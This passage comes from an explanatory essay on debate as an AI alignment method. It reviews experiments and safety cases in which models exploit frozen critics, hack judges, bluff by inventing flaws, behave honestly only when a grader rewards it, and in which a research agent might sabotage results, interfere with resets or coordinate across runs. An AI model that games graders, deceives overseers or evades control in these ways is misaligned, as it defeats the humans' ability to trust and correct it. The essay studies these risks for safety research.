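Two other papers study a different kind of critic, a network that gives a numerical score to a model's work. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) trained a model against a frozen critic on puzzles where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers. Between the 250th and 1,500th updates, the critic's score for the model's work rose from about 3 to more than 80, while the share of puzzles the model solved fell from 78% to zero. A better frozen critic didn't prevent this, so the researchers had to keep retraining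 the critic on the model's latest attempts.

But *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a frozen critic stayed about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones over 310 training steps. The training results depended on how the experimenters used the critic's scores. When the scores served directly as a continuous reward, the model at first did better than one trained with full supervision, then got worse as it exploited the critic's preference for answers of a certain length.

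So a model doesn't always exploit a fixed critic quickly. The puzzle experiment was an especially severe test because the training method used the critic's gradients, which show exactly how to change the model's output to raise the score, whereas a proposer in a debate has to find the critic's weaknesses by trial and error.

### The comparison that would decide

The table sets out the four experiments that bear most directly on the question.

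| | What learned or improved | Fixed opponent | Who decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia Alignment | Proposer and critic, by selection without training | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told never to concede | Qwen3.6-35B | A fixed critic helped; strengthening it made no measurable difference |
| Kenton and colleagues, preliminary runs | Proposer's weights | Frozen critics accessed through an API | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A fixed critic did no better than no critic |
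| Arnesen and colleagues | Weights of one model playing both sides | None | Fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo | Judge accuracy rose by 4 points with an opponent and did not rise without one |
| *RLAC* | Weights of the program writer and, in one version, the critic | A critic that did not learn | An external validator | A learning critic did 1.2 points better |

The results in the first two rows conflict on whether a fixed critic helps at all, but the critics, judges and tasks all differed, and only Kenton and colleagues changed any weights. Both results could be right if selection stops before the proposer has learned to beat the fixed critic. The evidence that having some opponent helps is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that the opponent must keep learning.

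A cleaner test would split one debate training run into two branches. The proposer and critic would be separate models and would train together until the critic stopped improving. The experimenters would then copy both models, freezing the critic in one branch and letting it keep learning in the other. Everything else would stay the same, including the judge, the word limit and the number of updates to the proposer. Because both branches would start with the same proposer and critic, any consistent difference in the proposer's later accuracy would come from the critic's continued learning.

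If the proposer's accuracy fell in the branch with the frozen critic but held steady in the other, self-play would be maintaining accuracy in a way that a fixed critic can't. If accuracy held steady in both, developers could train a critic once, inspect it for bluffing, and use it unchanged. A third branch with an untrained critic would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic's skill. To test whether practice at criticism improves the answers, the experimenters would need another complete run, with one model playing both roles from the beginning.

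These branches would have to run well past the point where accuracy peaks in single-player training, because a learning critic should matter most there. A collapse like the one in single-player training would be much easier to detect than a small difference. With accuracy near 75%, distinguishing a gap of one percentage point from chance would take roughly 15,000 independent answers from each branch, plus several repeated runs to check that the gap doesn't depend on the random seed.

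## Whether honesty learned in debate lasts outside it

Irving and colleagues say that, once training is over, people can take a debater's answer and skip the debate. It then matters how the proposer behaves with no opponent or judge, but neither the theory nor the experiments cover this. Debate experiments measure the proposer's accuracy during the game, and an equilibrium describes which behaviour wins when an opponent will object and a judge will rule.

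### Two proposers with the same rewards

Imagine two proposers. One gives its best answer to every question. The other gives its best answer when it expects a challenge, and otherwise gives whatever answer takes the least effort or will please the reader. During training, every answer faces a critic and a judge, so the two proposers behave alike:

P₁(answer | question, debate) = P₂(answer | question, debate)

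A proposer that is honest everywhere and one that is honest only in debate win the same debates and earn the same rewards. Even a perfect judge couldn't tell them apart, because they give identical answers in debate. Which one training produces depends on the starting model and on how the updates generalise.

The conditional proposer could arise without any intent to deceive. Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to prepare its solution for adversarial review and to convince a judge who might be less capable than itself. It received these instructions before every solution it practised. If it learned to associate careful checking with them, it might check less carefully when a user asks a question without them. Developers could keep the instructions after training, but the instructions would then describe an opponent who isn't there, and a capable model might work this out.

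For a model that pursues reward deliberately, what matters is how likely it thinks a debate is. Suppose a careless answer lowers its chance of winning by 0.4 if there is a debate, and saves effort worth 0.1 either way. If the model expects a debate with probability *c*, careful work pays when

0.4*c* > 0.1

or when *c* is above 25%. In training, *c* is 100%. If the model later concludes that nobody debates its answers, careful work stops paying, although its weights haven't changed. Debating a random third of its answers would keep this model careful, provided that it knew about the checks and still cared about their outcome.

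Irving and colleagues did not offer debate as a solution to changes in the situation a model faces, and they expected to need other methods for adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) and for keeping models safe while they explore. They warned that training could be unsafe even if the final equilibrium is honest. They hoped people would notice if one debater learned to manipulate the judge, perhaps because that debater began to win whenever it spoke first. Noticing would not help with a treacherous turn, in which a misaligned system's first successful manipulation also frees it from control.

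They did suggest that debaters could simulate debates after training to strengthen their answers. A model that argued against itself this way might keep some of the benefit of an opponent, but nobody would judge whether it argued fairly.

### Honest only when honesty pays

Researchers can try to tell the two proposers apart by changing what a model believes about its rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed these beliefs in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. Their experiment did not involve debate, but it had a grader, an automated process that scores a model's outputs much as a judge scores debaters. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

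The test of honesty had four steps:

1. Generate a large set of documents describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. Generate a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that it absorbs the beliefs.
4. Give both copies a coding task in which they must either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the task.

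The documents describe a grader and a leadership with conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted what the grader wanted. The researchers also kept the grader's preference out of the prompt, since models sometimes recognised a stated preference as a sign of a test. In one transcript they selected, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

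| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Broken promises fell from 24% to 9% in the cases where the grader rewards honesty, but the other cases show that the late version had come to depend much more on the grader. A developer who looked only at the first group would conclude that training had made the model more honest. If debate training had the same effect, a proposer would look most honest in the setting where developers measure it.

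These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a released model. The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than it had before, so the documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general. A debate judge may reward different things from those o3's graders rewarded. The experiment shows that honest behaviour can depend on the expected reward, but it doesn't show how often debate produces that kind of honesty.

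When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers usually train it on a wider range of situations. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work for a model that has learned to predict its grader, because correct predictions will earn high rewards in the new situations too. Adding more debate topics would still train the model only on debates. Even within debate, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that gains on some topics can fail to carry over to others.

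In one of Kenton and colleagues' transcripts, a proposer trained without a critic ended its solution to the problem about the secretary's letters with remarks about what it needed "to be rewarded". The prompt had mentioned a reward, so this is weak evidence about what the model was pursuing. Proposers trained in debates did not show the same kinds of judge hacking, but the researchers did not test how those proposers behaved when they expected no judge. They list debate's effect on deception and scheming as an open question.

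An experimenter could adapt the o3 test for this purpose. One copy of a debate-trained proposer would learn that judges reward confident answers while its developers want it to admit uncertainty, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the two copies then expressed very different levels of confidence on the same questions, their honesty would depend on the judge.

### What a safety case has to add

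Buhl and colleagues set out what else would have to be true for debate training to make a system safe. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, perhaps by reporting false results. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

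The safety case rests on four claims.

| Claim | Does the game support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to the game's equilibrium | Partly | Assurance that the models explored the strategies that earn high rewards |
| At that equilibrium, few answers are wrong | Yes, if the protocol and the judge are good enough | Evidence about the judge's systematic errors |
| Errors stay rare during deployment | No | Continued debates and retraining |
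| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | No | A setting in which serious harm would take many errors |

Only the claim about errors at equilibrium is mainly about the game. To support it, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores the whole tree of arguments and asks a judge about every branch. Their argument requires debate to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process to be right. The process could be wrong even though it explores every branch. For example, a debater might use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who looked at each branch separately might not notice.

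Rewards alone can't show that training has come close to equilibrium. A model's reward may level off because the model is playing as well as it can, or because it is avoiding some strategies so that training won't reinforce them. These might be honest strategies, such as making a good counterargument that the model is trying to hide from people.

Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the proposer and continuing to train the critic. If the critic can't lower the proposer's reward much, that is some evidence that the proposer hadn't been holding back. But the critic might be holding back too, especially if both started as the same model. Another idea is to sample many outputs from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much reward was available. The researchers call the lack of a reliable guarantee a major gap. More exploration also wouldn't necessarily help if the judge rewarded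 the wrong things.

To keep errors rare during deployment, developers would continue training the model, sending every answer and action to debate and updating the model at regular intervals. This would largely avoid the problem of a proposer that is careful only when challenged, because the challenges would continue. But it would not show that the proposer is honest without them, and developers would lose the convenience of using answers without holding debates.

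The finished paper would go through a further check. The developers would train a version of the model to assess papers, hold several debates about each one, and use the paper only if it passed every time. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, its chance of passing five would be

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. But if the paper exploited a weakness that the judge showed every time, it would pass all five as easily as one.

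The last claim is that the setting tolerates the errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues give a possible bound on the total harm, up to a constant factor:

*Lk*√*T* + *Lε*′*T*

Here *L* is the most harm that a single decision can do, *k* is the number of decisions between updates, *T* is the total number of decisions, and *ε*′ is the error rate at equilibrium. Dividing by *T* gives the average harm per decision:

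*Lk*/√*T* + *Lε*′

The part that depends on *k* shrinks as the deployment goes on, because the model keeps adapting. The part that depends on *ε*′ never shrinks, so the total harm keeps growing. That growth is tolerable only if a single bad decision can do very little harm.

To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a hostile system had chosen it. They then argue that producing a convincing false paper would take more bad actions than the agent could manage in one run. Suppose it would take 100 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run. If 1% of its actions are bad, it averages ten bad actions per run, far too few. But a 1% rate over 100 runs could also mean 99 faultless runs and one in which every action is bad.

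Retraining during the run might stop this, and the developers would reset the data centre to make it harder for runs to coordinate. Buhl and colleagues still worry that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

The claims about deployment fail when a few errors could do great harm, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be true of the most dangerous systems. They suggest, among other things, debating an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. They also say that their overall argument is not very strong with current techniques, and that nobody knows how far honest answers would lead to good behaviour when the system acts on its own.

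### Proposers told to give wrong answers

One experiment by Kenton and colleagues seems to test honesty more directly. They told the proposer to deceive the judge by solving the problem correctly in private, planting a subtle mistake, and presenting the wrong answer as if it were sincere. In some runs, they also told the critic to defend wrong solutions and invent flaws in correct ones so that the judge would reach the wrong verdict.

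At first the proposer obeyed the instruction to deceive, so accuracy started low. It often deceived clumsily, jumping to conclusions that its own working didn't support and sometimes revealing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training raised accuracy to about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt. By late in training, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems, which Kenton and colleagues think was the easier way to win.

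The result shows that rewards can overcome an instruction to lie. Debate was not necessary for this, since proposers trained without a critic also learned to ignore the instruction, but debate led to higher peak accuracy and kept the judge more reliable. With the weaker judge and no critic, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction over about the first 20% of training, then began hacking the judge.

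Rewards also overcame the opposite instruction, since critics given the "Honest Broker" prompt still learned to attack correct solutions. In both cases, the model learned to do what won debates, regardless of its prompt. A proposer that is honest only while a judge is watching would behave the same way. Kenton and colleagues call the prompts a relatively mild test and leave testing models that have already learned to be dishonest to future work.

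Their results on unfamiliar problems don't settle the question either. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was smaller with an AI judge than with an answer key. This difference grew when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, which widened the gap a lot with the answer key but only a little with the judge.

They warn that even a few exploitable problems could have a large effect, because tricks that fool a judge carry over so easily. The judge still gave the rewards on the new problems, so a small gap means only that it kept approving the proposer's work. It could do so because the proposer has learned mathematics or because its tricks carry over. The comparison doesn't show whether a model would stop using those tricks once the judge was gone or keep using them on people.

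### From a bluffing critic to a bluffing proposer

When one model plays both proposer and critic, teaching the critic to bluff also changes the weights that produce the proposer's answers. The model might learn only how to behave as a critic, but the worry is that it might instead learn that misleading people is rewarded.

Narrow training can have broad effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect responses. Each model was trained either to write code or to give advice in one field (health, law or car maintenance). The researchers then gave the models 44 unrelated prompts, such as one asking what the model would do if it ruled the world. Models from several of these areas showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The effect was stronger in models without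 safety training.

Like debaters, these models learned from a numerical reward, not from examples of bad behaviour to copy. But giving harmful advice is quite different from overstating a flaw in a solution. Reward hacking on real coding tasks is a closer comparison, since it also involves winning approval without doing the job properly. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after that training, but they did find more deception and sabotage of oversight.

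MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied the same danger in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Kenton and colleagues cite for the finding that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. Højmark and colleagues also report that an open model trained to reward-hack became more sensitive to its grader's preferences, with its average shift towards them rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. None of these studies trained debaters, so while they show that misbehaviour can spread, they don't establish that it would spread from critic to proposer.

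The critic's instructions may affect how far its behaviour spreads. Højmark and colleagues mention inoculation prompting, which they say helps only partly. Developers request the behaviour that training will reward, so that the model doesn't learn to disobey them. By this reasoning, the "Honest Broker" prompt could be the riskier choice, because the critic earned rewards by doing what the prompt forbade. An instruction to make the strongest case against a solution fits the reward better, though inventing flaws still goes beyond that instruction.

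The proposer's own training might also counteract the critic's. Wang and colleagues found that the damage from mixed training data depended on the share of incorrect examples, and that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But a proposer's rewards come from a fallible judge, so training on them is not the same as training on good examples.

The most direct evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, in which they told both debaters to mislead. Training never stopped the critic from inventing arithmetic errors, but the proposer, which used the same weights, still became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic. In that experiment, at least, bluffing as a critic did not lead the model to give more wrong answers.

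But the researchers measured only final answers to mathematics problems, and a judge was still present. A model can give the right answer and still exaggerate how certain it is or misrepresent how it got there. The proposer adopted some of the critic's emphatic and accusatory style in its rebuttals to the weaker judge, but it could have learned this from its own rewards.

Developers can keep the critic's false objections away from users by using only the proposer's answers. If the two roles have separate weights, developers can also discard the critic. If they share weights, however, the deployed model has itself learned to bluff as the critic, and developers are relying on it not to do so as the proposer. In Buhl and colleagues' plan, the critic also keeps working throughout deployment, so its habits continue to affect the rewards.

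Users may also ask a model to do work much like the critic's, such as checking a proof or reviewing a program. A model that had learned to attack nearly every solution would be a poor reviewer, even if it solved problems accurately. Developers could test for this by giving the model correct solutions to review, with no debate and no mention of a judge, and counting how often it invents a flaw.
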